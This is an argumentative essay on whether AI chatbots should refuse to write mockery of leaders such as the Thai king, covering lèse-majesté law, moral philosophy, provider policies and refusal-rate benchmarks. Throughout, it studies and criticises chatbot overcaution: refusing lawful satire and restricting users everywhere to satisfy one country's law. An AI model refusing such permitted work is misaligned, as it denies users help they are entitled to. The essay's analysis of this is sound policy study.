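The fullest defence of protecting a leader's dignity is *The law of inviolability in Thailand*, by the Thai law professor Uwanno (2009). He wrote that most Thais think of the king as a father, so unfair criticism of him feels like an attack on their own parent. He pointed out that Thai law also punishes other crimes more harshly when they violate a close relationship or something revered. Killing a parent carried a mandatory death sentence, unlike killing a stranger, and stealing a Buddha image carried a longer prison term than ordinary theft.

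Thai officials have made the same case. In the 2024 ruling that Haberkorn translated, the Constitutional Court said the king is the heart of the people and keeps the nation united, and concluded that offences against the monarchy are offences against national security. After the 2014 coup, a junta spokesman told military attachés from 25 countries that insults to the monarchy "affect the hearts of many Thai people", according to Khaosod English's *Thai junta to diplomats*. In *Comments on OHCHR’s Press Release Regarding Legal Proceedings under Section 112* (2017), Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the monarchy as a unifying institution closely linked to Thais' sense of identity.

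Defending the arrest in Indonesia over a depiction of presidents kissing, Farizal Pranata Bahri told VOI that a president is a symbol of government. This is a more modest claim than calling a leader the heart of a people.

### Whether a leader embodies anyone

Uwanno did not think every king has this bond with his people. He contrasted the Thai monarchy with the Scandinavian ones, whose members ride bicycles and whose ties to the public he considered less prominent. He attributed the Thai bond to what King Bhumibol had done in more than 60 years on the throne, including over 3,000 development projects and his interventions in the political crises of 1973 and 1992. By that explanation, a king has to earn the bond. Bhumibol died in 2016, and Article 112 has protected his son as king ever since, whether or not Thais feel the same way about him.

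The claim that a leader embodies the community is even harder to defend for an elected president. About four in ten Indonesian voters chose someone other than Prabowo Subianto in 2024. He can sign treaties on their behalf without embodying them, and they may enjoy a joke about him.

The leader's role as a national symbol is a weak reason to protect his dignity. Someone who mocks a president usually objects to him rather than to the country, often because they think he is bad for it. Their contempt for him may come from the same attachment to the nation that his defenders want to protect.

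Some insults to a leader also harm other people. A cartoon of Barack Obama as an ape demeans Black people in general because it attacks him for his race, which gives a chatbot a good reason to refuse to draw it. But the cartoon would demean them just as much if it showed a Black bus driver, so this is not a reason to protect leaders in particular.

### Insults and public order

A liberal should take the claim about public order seriously, because riots harm people. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, and he accepted that speech could sometimes cause such harm. In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, because the mob makes the same opinion dangerous. A limerick in a private chat is even less likely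 to incite a mob than a newspaper article.

In Thailand, an alleged insult has preceded deadly violence at least once. ARTICLE 19 notes that in October 1976, opponents of the students protesting at Thammasat University accused them of mocking the crown prince. Police and right-wing crowds then attacked the campus and killed dozens of people. The killers were on the side that claimed to be defending the prince, and the new junta responded by raising the penalty for insults. Although those students might have lived if nobody had thought they were insulting him, a rule that silences speakers whenever their opponents might turn violent gives the most protection to the groups most willing to riot.

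Many insults have no prospect of causing disorder. A Thai court sentenced Harry Nicolaides, an Australian, to three years in prison over a self-published novel that threatened nobody's safety and had reportedly sold seven copies. Uwanno presents the case as an example of royal mercy, because the king pardoned Nicolaides after he had served little more than a month.

### Harm and offence

The remaining harm to consider is hurt feelings. Thais who revere the king are sincerely hurt when someone mocks him. Mill noticed that some people treat any conduct they dislike as an injury to themselves. He argued that their feelings should not count equally with those of the person whose opinion offends them, just as a thief's wish to take a purse does not count equally with the owner's wish to keep it.

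Uwanno cites a more recent philosopher, the American Joel Feinberg, to support the view that a society may fairly criminalise what its members agree is harmful to it. Feinberg's own definition of harm fits that view poorly. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he defined harm, for the purposes of criminal law, as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, and people can't create such a setback just by agreeing that it exists. For example, every household in a street might agree that the new neighbours' religion harms the street, but the neighbours' prayers would still leave nobody there worse off.

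Uwanno seems willing to accept that his test permits sodomy laws. He lists them among the limits on freedom that a society may set according to its culture, and says no democrat would call a country undemocratic for having them. Readers who think these laws are unjust to gay people have a strong reason to reject the test, whatever they think about kings.

Feinberg still thought the law could sometimes restrict offensive conduct. In *Offense to Others* (1985), he imagined a bus passenger who must either sit through one disgusting spectacle after another or get off and be late. He weighed how intense and lasting the offence was, how easily people could avoid it, and how much value the conduct had. He gave political opinion so much weight that the offensiveness of an opinion could never justify a ban, though an offensive way of expressing it sometimes could.

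By these standards, the limerick is a very easy case, because the only person who reads it asked for it and can close the window. Shouting it through a loudspeaker at mourners queuing for a royal funeral would be different, because they can't leave without giving up something important to them.

### Dignity and honour

A defender of restrictions can argue that an insult attacks the leader's dignity, rather than appeal to the leader's feelings. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron supports laws against hate speech, so he has no general objection to restricting words. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), he treats dignity as a person's standing as an equal member of society, someone who can walk down the street or apply for a job confident that others accept them. He argues that hate speech threatens that confidence. He distinguishes this harm from offence, and thinks the law should not protect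 people's feelings.

A limerick about the King of Thailand doesn't threaten his standing in this sense. It won't lead a landlord to refuse him housing, for example. But it can reduce his honour, the respect owed to his rank, which he can have only if others rank below him.

The ideas of dignity and honour overlap partly because of their history. In *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy* (2004), the American legal historian James Whitman argues that modern European protections of dignity grew out of old rules about honour. Aristocrats could once demand respect, and in his account French and German law gradually extended that privilege to everybody, so that a German bus driver can now sue over an insult. Insult laws that favour leaders preserve the older arrangement, although their defenders now often appeal to dignity rather than honour.

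Uwanno describes such an arrangement approvingly. When he wrote, insulting an ordinary Thai to his face carried at most a month in prison, and insulting an official at most a year. Insulting a foreign head of state carried one to seven years, and insulting the king carried the longest terms. He wrote that the code ranks these offences by people's status, in line with Thai ethics. Indonesia's Constitutional Court had already rejected this kind of ranking in 2006. *Tinjauan Kritis terhadap Ketentuan Tindak Pidana Penghinaan Presiden dalam Kuhp Baru* (2025) notes that the court called the old offence of insulting the president discriminatory because it placed the president above other citizens.

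Uwanno replies that fairness sometimes requires treating people unequally, and he compares the protection of leaders with extra help for disabled people. But that help makes up for a disadvantage, and kings already have guards and spokesmen.

New Mandala's *Anand's speech on the people's king*, an extract from a 2007 speech by former prime minister Anand Panyarachun, contains a better reply. Anand said that by convention the king can't answer his critics. A monarch who must stay above politics can't call a press conference to deny false stories, as a politician can. This is a real disadvantage, but it justifies much less than Article 112, because the palace could issue corrections or bring an ordinary defamation case. Neither would help much against a limerick, but a limerick makes no claim that needs correcting.

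### When the leader is sacred

Someone who kneels before the king's portrait could understand all this and still feel that it misses the point. To them, the king is not just a high-ranking official, and even weighing an insult to him against the freedom to joke may seem disrespectful. Uwanno says Thais react to unfair criticism of the king much as they would if someone demeaned the Buddha, and he compares the law with limits on speech about the Prophet in Muslim countries.

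A believer who holds the king sacred feels what Feinberg called "profound offence" when someone insults the king. People feel the same kind of offence when somebody mistreats a corpse or desecrates a holy object, even if they only hear about it later. Feinberg thought it was deeper than the disgust a passenger feels at offensive behaviour on a bus. But he also saw that people feel it because they already think the act is wrong, so their feeling can't be what makes it wrong. The believer therefore needs a separate reason why others must treat the king as sacred.

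Reverence gives believers duties, but it is much less clear how it could give any to a Thai atheist or to someone in Australia. A country with several faiths would also struggle to enforce reverence for everything its people hold sacred, since one group's devotion can be blasphemy to another.

The comparison with the Buddha is also weak because the monarchy, unlike the Buddha, has a budget and political power. Haberkorn describes how Thailand's 2020 protest movement demanded limits on the monarchy's political and economic power, and more transparency. If reverence puts the king beyond question, people can't question how the monarchy uses its power and money.

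Believers can fairly expect some consideration. If a user says he wants a filthy poem about the king to push under a grieving royalist neighbour's door, the chatbot should decline because he is trying to torment her. It should decline to write a similar poem about her late husband for the same reason.

### Harm in different cultures

Uwanno also argues that harm itself varies from one society to another. He calls applying one's own ideas of right and wrong to the whole world "ethical absolutism" and recommends "ethical relativism" instead. He describes anyone who wants a single standard for all societies as an ethical despot. But the demand that nobody impose their standards on others is itself a standard that he applies to everyone. A consistent relativist would have to accept that imposing standards on others is right for societies that believe in it.

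It is more charitable to read him as a pluralist, since he also insists that democracy, equality and freedom must survive everywhere and that each society may work out the details. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer better explains how that could work in *Thick and Thin* (1994). He recalls watching people march through Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what they meant and supported them, although he might have disagreed with them about, say, how to run a health service. Walzer calls the part of morality that strangers can recognise in each other "thin" and a particular society's detailed morality "thick". He argues that people learn a thick morality first and discover the overlap at moments like the one in Prague, rather than starting with the thin part and adding local detail.

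Nearly everyone can accept "do no harm" because it leaves open what harm is. A Thai royalist and an Australian republican could both want a chatbot to follow it, yet expect opposite responses to a request for a limerick mocking a monarch. A provider that tells its model to avoid harm is therefore not neutral between them. If the provider doesn't define harm, the model's standard will come by default from its training text and the people who rate its answers.

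Even if relativism were true, it would be a poor reason to refuse the limerick in Brisbane, because each society, including Australia, could set its own limits. Applying Thai limits to Australians would do what Uwanno complains about.

### Why one person sees a victim and another doesn't

In a 1993 study, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked people in Brazil and Philadelphia about acts that seemed disrespectful but harmless, such as a woman cutting up her old national flag and cleaning her bathroom with the pieces. Poorer participants were generally more likely than richer ones to call these acts wrong and to want somebody to stop them. Haidt had written the stories so that nobody would get hurt, but he reports in *The Righteous Mind* (2012) that people claimed to see a victim in 38 per cent of cases.

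Haidt's explanation is that morality rests on several foundations, including care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to the group, respect for authority and a sense of the sacred. In later work with Jesse Graham and Brian Nosek, he found that American liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives drew on all the foundations more evenly. On this view, a royalist may condemn the limerick as disrespectful without thinking it hurts anyone.

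Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray disagree, arguing in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018) that people across the political spectrum condemn an act when they perceive someone deliberately damaging a vulnerable victim, but differ over which acts do this. On this view, a royalist who objects to the limerick really does see a victim, perhaps the king, the nation, or children who will grow up without respect for anything. Uwanno's articles fit this theory fairly well, since he works hard to describe lèse-majesté as a harm. But he was a lawyer answering foreign critics, and may have chosen that word because they would find it persuasive.

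Both theories explain why people who defend insult laws are usually sincere, but neither shows that they are right. A sincere perception of harm can be mistaken, as it was when people believed that their neighbours' witchcraft had killed their cows. This matters for alignment tuning because raters who care a great deal about authority will probably mark down the limerick, and others won't. By averaging their scores, the provider could learn how common each reaction is among its raters, but not whether the limerick harms anyone.

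### Who speaks for a culture

Uwanno's argument depends on a consensus among Thais, but by 2020 many plainly did not share it. According to Haberkorn, the protesters wanted the prime minister to resign, a new constitution, and reform of the monarchy. A student group at Thammasat set out the monarchy reforms in ten points, which included revoking Article 112. ARTICLE 19 describes thousands of people openly questioning the monarchy's role in politics, which Thais had rarely done before. In 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled that the calls for reform amounted to an attempt to overthrow the system of government.

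The protesters may have been a minority, and they were not a representative sample. But nobody can reliably measure how many Thais support the law while opponents can face prison for saying so, and people's silence is very weak evidence that they agree with it. David Kaye, a former UN expert on free expression who wrote the preface to ARTICLE 19's report, mentions a human rights defender whom the authorities were investigating merely for citing, in a speech, Kaye's criticism of the law.

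*T-politics* reports that the Thai political scientist Kasian Tejapira thinks the authorities should listen to foreign opinion about lèse-majesté, but that the right to keep or change the law belongs to Thais. That is sensible, but Thais can decide the matter only if they are free to discuss it, including to say when society's norms have changed. Uwanno himself ended his series by saying that the offence is impermanent, as Buddhism teaches all things are, and will change with those norms.

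A provider that defers to "Thai culture" here is therefore taking one side in an argument among Thais. It is also withholding help from the other side, whose members are more likely to ask for a critical flyer.

### Cases that strain the argument

If a user asks for a limerick mocking the king, laughs at it and deletes it, nobody who reveres the king hears of it. Someone who wants to protect the king's dignity could reply that the insult still wrongs the community, as some of Haidt's participants said about the flag, or that millions of private jokes would gradually reduce respect for the monarchy. The second reply is better, but it depends on counting a change in people's opinion of the king as a harm. By that standard, every persuasive argument for a republic would also be harmful.

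A true accusation raises the opposite problem, because it may badly damage a leader without wronging him. Suppose a chatbot accurately summarises court records showing that a president took bribes, and he loses office as a result. This sets back his interests far more than a limerick could. But he has no right to a reputation that depends on people not knowing the truth, so the setback is not wrongful and, in Feinberg's sense, not a harm. The Thai foreign ministry says that Article 112 protects royal reputations much as libel law protects everyone else's, but the comparison fails here because truth is no defence under Article 112.

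Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, is dead and can't feel an insult, but Feinberg thought that some of a person's interests survive them, including the interest in a good name. Someone who invents a massacre and blames it on Atatürk may therefore wrong him, and certainly misleads the living. The same reasoning doesn't apply to ridicule that makes no false claims. People need to argue about what a founder did, even though he may embody the nation better than any serving politician because he no longer competes for votes. A chatbot that treated every hostile judgement of him as harmful would be of little use to a history student.

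Indonesia's special offence of insulting the president or vice-president does not cover their predecessors. Joko Widodo's feelings and dignity were the same the day after he left office in October 2024 as the day before, and most of his admirers presumably still admired him. If the offence existed to protect any of these, it would have no reason to exclude former presidents. It must therefore protect the office, which he no longer held.

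King Bhumibol himself took a position that is awkward for Thai royalists. In his birthday speech on 4 December 2005, he rejected the idea that a king can do no wrong, because it treats him as less than human. "Actually, I want them to criticize," he said, in a translation that IFEX quotes from a Bangkok newspaper. The speech affected politics at once. Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra had been suing a prominent critic for more than two billion baht, and Asia Times' *The king steps in* (2005) reports that his lawyers dropped the six cases two days after the speech.

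People who quote the king's speech to argue against Article 112 often leave out its less liberal parts. In the longer passage that Uwanno prints, the king says that he doesn't like insults and that people who insult him ought to go to jail. He objects to punishing them mainly because this causes trouble for the king. He invited criticism and discouraged prosecutions, but he did not welcome abuse or ask for the law's repeal.

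Thai prosecutors do not seem to have become more restrained. ARTICLE 19 cites 329 recorded lèse-majesté cases from 1947 to 2005, fewer than six a year. Court figures for 2007 to 2016, a period almost entirely within Bhumibol's reign, show 837 cases, or about 84 a year. The counts come from different sources and may not measure quite the same thing, but a fifteenfold difference is too large to attribute to record-keeping.

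Uwanno answers that the father may not want to take offence, but his children still want to protect him. On this argument, the injured party is no longer the king but his followers. The argument is therefore not about a leader's dignity, because the followers are claiming to be wounded by words that the king himself said he could live with.

Indonesia's Constitutional Court took the opposite approach in August 2026. Republika's *MK Kabulkan Sebagian Gugatan Pasal Penghinaan kepada Presiden* (2026) reports that it made the leader's own complaint a strict condition of any prosecution. Putra (2026), in *MK*, adds that relatives, supporters and volunteers can't complain on the leader's behalf, so the law doesn't treat an upset supporter as a victim. A chatbot that refuses to mock Prabowo is stricter than this rule, because it refuses even though he hasn't complained.

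The same court struck down the offence of insulting the government that month. Bayuni (2026), in *A small victory for big freedom*, welcomes that ruling, arguing that a government institution "has no feelings to hurt". Reuters' *Indonesian activists hail ruling to strike down ban on insulting government* (2026) reports that activists doubted it would make much difference, and Hanung (2026), in *Activists remain wary as court narrows presidential insult provisions*, describes growing intimidation of critics.

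### Keeping the user out of prison

Another argument for refusing is that it protects the user, rather than the leader's dignity. A chatbot that writes the limerick for someone in Bangkok may help to put that person in prison. Some of the models in the Oversight Board's test gave this kind of reason, and the danger is real. Thai courts have punished people for far less than a limerick, and Haberkorn's list of what led to prosecutions includes bathroom graffiti and conversations in taxis.

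But the law creates this danger, and without the law the limerick would be harmless. If a gang beats up anyone who wears a red scarf in the park, telling a friend to leave hers at home is good advice. That doesn't make the scarf harmful, and nobody would credit the gang with preventing injuries to people who obey it. Similarly, the user's safety can be a reason for a chatbot to take care, but it can't show that mocking the king is wrong.

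Mill argued that a passer-by may grab someone who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and still wants to cross, the passer-by should let him decide. A chatbot nearly always has time to give a warning. It can tell a user who wants a satirical poem about the Thai king that Thai courts imprison people for insulting him and that showing the poem to anyone is risky, and then write it. A Thai human rights lawyer who asks for satire already knows far more about these risks than the warning would tell them.

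Refusal makes more sense when a warning can't prevent the harm. A child may not understand the warning, and ARTICLE 19 describes a 16-year-old who faced up to fifteen years in prison over a message on his shirt. The user may also be putting others at risk, for instance by asking for a leaflet that names a classmate. And if the chatbot posts its answer directly to a public page, as Grok does when it replies on X, the user has no chance to reconsider. In the last two cases, the chatbot could remove most of the danger by leaving out the name or answering privately, so it may not need to refuse the poem itself.

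Refusing also protects the user less than it seems to. The company may have stored the request by the time the chatbot declines it, and police who obtained the record would still see what the user wanted.

Most users in Brisbane are in no danger, so none of this applies to them. Someone about to fly to Phuket might be glad of a warning, as Nicolaides probably would have been. Exiles are an exception, because danger can follow them. ARTICLE 19 mentions Wanchalearm Satsaksit, a Thai activist who disappeared in Cambodia in June 2020. But exiles know why they left, and many left so that they could keep criticising.

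Under the argument from safety, the harsher the punishment, the stronger the reason to refuse. If a provider applied this argument everywhere, a government could make its penalties harsher to stop chatbots around the world from criticizing its leader, and the countries that treat critics worst would get the most protection from criticism.

### What the refusals cost

A model is never meant only to avoid harm. Chatbots write scathing restaurant reviews that could drive away customers, and they help people end relationships, because the user has a good reason to ask and the hurt doesn't wrong anyone. So even someone who counts royalists' distress as a harm has to weigh it against the harms of refusing.

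The worst of those harms fall on speakers. Kaye mentions a civil servant in her sixties whom a court sentenced to 43 years in prison for reposting video clips. No chatbot refusal is remotely comparable, but the two are indirectly connected. A company that classes mockery of a king as harmful has accepted the main premise of the case for imprisoning her, even if it thinks 43 years is far too long.

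Citizens can also lose information. Refusing one limerick does little harm, but a model trained to be overly cautious about a king may also give a vague answer when someone asks what the protesters' ten points were. ARTICLE 19 argues that scrutiny matters more for monarchs than for elected leaders, because voters can't remove a monarch. Bhumibol gave a monarch's reason for accepting scrutiny, saying he wanted to know whether people agreed with what he did.

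Refusals also affect some people more than others. A newspaper columnist hardly needs a chatbot to mock a king, but someone who struggles to write, or who writes in a second language, may have no other help with a complaint about how the palace spends public money.

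## What a provider can do about an insult law

A provider may decide that a limerick about the King of Thailand wrongs nobody, and then receive a Thai court order to stop its chatbot from writing such limericks. It could follow the order everywhere, follow it only in Thailand, let the chatbot write the limericks but warn users about the law, refuse the order and risk having its service blocked, or withdraw from Thailand.

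There seems to be no public record of a Thai order to an AI company over Article 112. A company whose model already refuses requests to insult the monarchy is therefore probably restricting more than Thailand has asked it to.

### The cost of each option

Applying a country's insult law to users everywhere is the easiest option to run, because the company needs only one set of rules and doesn't have to know where its users are. But it also restricts users abroad, and the restrictions grow with every government that makes the same demand. A company that had obeyed Thailand this way would find it awkward to refuse Turkey or Saudi Arabia, and its chatbot could end up mocking only the leaders who tolerate mockery.

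If a provider obeys an insult law only within the country that passed it, only people already restricted by that law lose access to the content. Thailand blocked YouTube in 2007 over videos mocking King Bhumibol and restored access about five months later, after Google agreed to hide such videos from viewers there. *Google's Gatekeepers* (Jeffrey Rosen, 2008) describes how a Turkish prosecutor asked Google for a worldwide block on videos insulting Atatürk, to protect the sensitivities of Turks living abroad. Google refused, and Turkey later blocked YouTube for more than two years.

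A warning leaves the decision to the user, but it won't satisfy a court that has ordered the company not to write the limerick. It is mainly an option for a company that has received no order or has decided to disobey one.

A company that refuses an order may be blocked across the whole country. In 2024 X refused a Brazilian Supreme Court judge's order to suspend certain accounts. Brazil blocked the site for more than five weeks, and X gave in. If Thailand blocked a chatbot, students and small businesses that had never wanted a joke about the king would lose access too. The government would have to justify the block to them, which might make it hesitate once enough people depended on the service.

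A provider that leaves the country no longer has to censor anyone. Google closed its censored search site in mainland China in 2010 for roughly this reason. Its users there then have to rely on local services, which will probably censor more.

### Why a model is harder to geo-block than a post

A court that wants Google to hide a YouTube video can give it the video's address. In July 2025, X could hide some of Grok's insults from people in Turkey because Grok had published them as posts, which also have addresses. A limerick in a private chat doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and the next person who asks will probably get a different one, so the provider has to predict which answers would break the law and build a filter that recognises them.

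That filter will make mistakes. If it blocks every answer containing the king's name, it will block answers that give his date of birth, much as Chinese filters have deleted harmless answers naming Xi Jinping. If it blocks only insulting answers, it has to apply a law whose reach is hard to predict. A court convicted a man under that law for selling calendars with ducks on them, so a nervous company will set the filter to block too much.

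Habits that a model learns in training cause a different problem, because they apply in Australia as well as Thailand. To treat the two countries differently, a company needs a model that is willing to write the limerick, plus an instruction or filter that stops it from doing so in Thailand. The Oversight Board similarly says that firms building products on other companies' models can add their own restrictions, but may find it much harder to override those already in the model.

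Even telling which country a user is in is difficult. A virtual private network (VPN) can make someone in Bangkok appear to be in Singapore. When a firm builds an app on the model, requests reach the provider from the firm's server, wherever the firm's customers are. A provider could put the user's country in the system prompt and tell the model to follow local law, but the model would then have to interpret a law that Thai judges keep widening.

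### The same limerick in five situations

Suppose Thailand has ordered a provider to stop its model from mocking the king, and someone asks for a limerick mocking him. The table shows what happens under each option.

| Who asks | Obey everywhere | Geo-block Thailand | Write it with a warning | Refuse the order | Leave Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User in Bangkok | No limerick | No limerick | Limerick, with a warning about prison | Limerick, until Thailand blocks the service | No chatbot |
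| User in Brisbane | No limerick | Limerick | Limerick; the warning helps only before a trip to Thailand | Limerick | Limerick |
| Thai exile in Paris | No limerick | Limerick, if the company goes by location | Limerick, with a warning the exile hardly needs | Limerick | Limerick, unless the account is tied to Thailand |
| Thai customer of an American firm's app | No limerick | Limerick, unless the firm passes on the customer's location | Limerick; the firm's app may drop the warning | Limerick, with some legal risk for the firm | No app, if the provider bars the firm from serving Thailand |
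| Someone running a downloaded model | No limerick, if the refusal is in the weights | No effect | Warning only if the model learned to give one | Limerick, if the weights allow it | No effect on existing copies |

Obeying the law everywhere gives the user in Bangkok the same result as geo-blocking, so it doesn't protect that user any further. It also denies the limerick to people in Brisbane and Paris. A provider would need some other reason to prefer it, such as a threat to its staff.

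A company should decide whether to apply Thailand's insult law based on the user's location. If it went by nationality, language or a Thai phone number, it would also apply the law to exiles who have left the country.

If the American firm makes a greeting-card app, for example, it knows far more about its customers than the provider does, including where they live and whether they are about to post the verse publicly. It is better placed to warn them or block the request, but it can do so only if the provider has told it how the model behaves. If the model refuses on its own, the firm may find out from a customer's complaint.

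Once someone has downloaded a model, no company can filter their requests or the model's answers. A Thai court could order a website to hide the file from people in Thailand, but that wouldn't affect copies they already had. A company that publishes weights therefore decides once, in training, how the model will handle insults in every country where people use it. A downloaded model is also fairly safe for someone in Bangkok who wants an insulting limerick, because no company receives the request.

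### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have promised

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, though the company says they don't yet fully follow it. Most of its rules favour allowing the limerick. Models should avoid gratuitous abuse of individuals by default, but users can ask for it. In one example, a model roasts a balding professor at his own request. Models may also write political material about a particular politician, as long as they don't tailor it to manipulate a specific person or group.

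OpenAI tells its models to obey applicable law, including local law in "local deployments", and adds that which law applies may depend on where the user and the developer are. It is unclear whether "local deployments" include ordinary ChatGPT used in Bangkok or only a version made for Thailand. OpenAI also forbids using its models to erode participation in civic processes, and some people would say that enforcing Article 112 does that.

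When the law forces a model to leave something out, OpenAI requires the model to say so in each response and to state what type of information was removed and why. The user in Bangkok would then at least learn that the model withheld the limerick because of a law. OpenAI makes its wider promise of transparency only for its own consumer products, and only encourages firms that build on its models to do the same. It revised the document in August 2026, but none of the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern local law.

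OpenAI also offers governments customised versions of ChatGPT, and is testing one with students in Estonia. OpenAI promises in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that such versions may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. This promise protects an answer about what Thai protesters demanded better than it protects a limerick, which contains few facts. The *Model Spec* limits what localisation can override but makes an exception for legal compliance, so a government that wants more than a change of tone has a reason to pass a law.

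eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a version of ChatGPT suited to the United Arab Emirates' dialect, culture and law. If that version follows the Emirati warning about unapproved images and refuses to draw a sheikh, OpenAI should tell users which law is responsible. Outsiders could test whether it does.

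Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its models to have, though it notes that some specialised models don't fully fit the document. In an update on elections, Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, and that it repeats this instruction in the system prompt on its own website. Under the constitution, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why. This is weaker than OpenAI's rule, because a user could learn that the request had failed without learning that a law was involved.

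Anthropic measures even-handedness by giving a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides and comparing the answers. According to AiNews, its 2025 test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and included requests for humour. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) noted that Anthropic admitted there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias.

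The Oversight Board also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it listed as "Claude Sonnet 4", and found that it had one of the largest gaps between restrictive and permissive countries. The two results are compatible, because a model can treat the American left and right alike and still mock Charles III more readily than the King of Thailand. Anthropic could test for this with the same method by pairing leaders instead of ideologies.

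xAI had the loosest rules of eight companies whose terms Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) collected in mid-2025. It was the only one with no policy on hate speech or disinformation. It warned users to expect coarse language and crude humour, and asked them not to mislead people about the nature and source of what Grok produced. Those terms would allow a filthy limerick but not a fake confession that someone passes off as real. They didn't settle what would happen when a government objected, and xAI removed posts after the row in Turkey.

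### Midjourney's block on Xi Jinping

Midjourney, an American image generator, blocked pictures of Xi Jinping in 2022. Users could still make pictures of Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin, and PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) described Xi as the only world leader on the banned list. The block became widely known after the Washington Post reported it in 2023. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, would not publish the full list of restricted terms, according to Techdirt.

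Holz had explained the block on Discord, the chat service where people used the generator. He wanted to "minimize drama", and according to Fox News, he said the block came only after users had abused the tool. He said that political satire was not acceptable in China and would at some point endanger people there who used the service. In a fuller version of the quotation, which the blogger Boucher took from the Post, Holz said that Chinese people's access to the technology mattered more than other users' satire.

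This argument has some merit, because a new way of making pictures could be worth more to many people in China than jokes about Xi are to people in California. But Holz gave no evidence that satire made in California would endanger anyone in China, or that China had asked for the block. Geo-blocking would have been an unreliable alternative, since China blocks Discord and people there would have needed a VPN, which hides their location. Boucher objected that singling out one leader was an odd way to minimise drama, and the block also rewarded that leader for having the strictest censors.

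In March 2024 Midjourney also blocked pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump because of the coming American election. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Trump and Biden Ahead of Election* (2024) reports that the Associated Press asked for a picture of the two men shaking hands at the beach and got a warning about a banned prompt. Nover's *Midjourney quiets down politics* reports that Holz told users he didn't really care about political speech. The company does not seem to have said publicly since then whether any of these blocks still apply.

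In March 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT's new image generator depict adult public figures but allowed those figures to opt out. This is much looser than the Emirati approval rule, but a leader who opts out can still stop an obvious cartoon without showing that it would deceive anyone. An opt-out limited to realistic fakes would be easier to defend.

### How much a company can change

When SpeechMap tested whether xAI's Grok 4 Fast would help with controversial speech, the model scored about 78 per cent, while xAI's models typically score above 90. Someone at xAI contacted SpeechMap, the company changed the model's system prompt, and SpeechMap tested it again. The version that answers without reasoning first rose from 77.9 to 97.9 per cent, and the reasoning version from 77.5 to 94.1.

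In the non-reasoning version, the change removed about nine in ten of the failures. A company can therefore change a model's behavior a lot by editing a few instructions, at least if the weights don't also restrict its answers. SpeechMap's questions cover controversial speech in general, so they don't show how the edit affected jokes about leaders. The same version refused no flyers or limericks in the Oversight Board's test, but the Board's instruction to obey the user exactly may explain that just as well as xAI's tuning.

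SpeechMap also ranks companies, giving most weight to their recent models. Out of 19 companies, xAI came first, the French company Mistral second, OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th. A company ranks higher if its models help with almost anything controversial, so a high rank is not always a good sign, and SpeechMap says that 100 per cent was never the goal.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, at the think tank The Future of Free Speech, scored eight models and their makers on 27 policy questions about matters such as training, terms of service and openness with users. They also gave each model 64 lawful but controversial requests in August and September 2025. Some asked for the arguments behind a position, and others for a Facebook post promoting it.

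| Model | Overall score | Arguments written | Facebook posts written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 100% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 4 | 58% | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 46% | 100% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22% | 75% | 40% |

The answers account for only 16 of the 66 possible points, which is why Mistral's model came sixth despite writing almost all of the 64 items, and GPT-5 came second despite writing no more of them than DeepSeek's model. The last column is the most useful for someone who wants a limerick today. The overall score is a better measure of whether a company has made any commitment that would stop it from changing its policy next month.

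Only the two Chinese models refused to set out arguments, and they did so only on subjects sensitive in China, such as Xi's consolidation of power. The researchers asked each question once, in English, so small differences mean little. The large changes since their first test, in February 2024, are harder to dismiss. Anthropic's acceptance rate rose from 36 to 73 per cent and Google's from 46 to 91, although the researchers had also added questions.

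### Standards that companies could follow

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the usual starting point. Under Principle 23, companies should obey the law wherever they operate and, when local law conflicts with human rights, "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights". This favours the narrowest compliance with Thai law without requiring a company to break it, so a provider should geo-block the limerick before it considers a worldwide refusal. Principle 19 extends a company's responsibility to harm linked to its business relationships. The Oversight Board takes this to mean that providers should help firms that build on their models understand when government pressure has influenced an answer.

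The Guiding Principles don't legally bind companies, and they give little guidance on how to respond to a government order. The Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, investors, academics and campaigners, has more practical rules. Its members should ask governments for written demands that cite their legal basis, interpret those demands narrowly, and consider challenging them in court. They should also tell users when they have blocked something and on whose authority.

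The Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish their policy on government demands and disclose how they responded to any that affected a model, from training through to after release. It also wants a notice whenever a law, a company policy or government pressure has influenced an answer, naming the country and the restriction. Meta began giving its social media users this kind of explanation for removed posts in 2024, after the Board recommended it. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues compared eight companies and found limited disclosure of state requests, with Google doing best.

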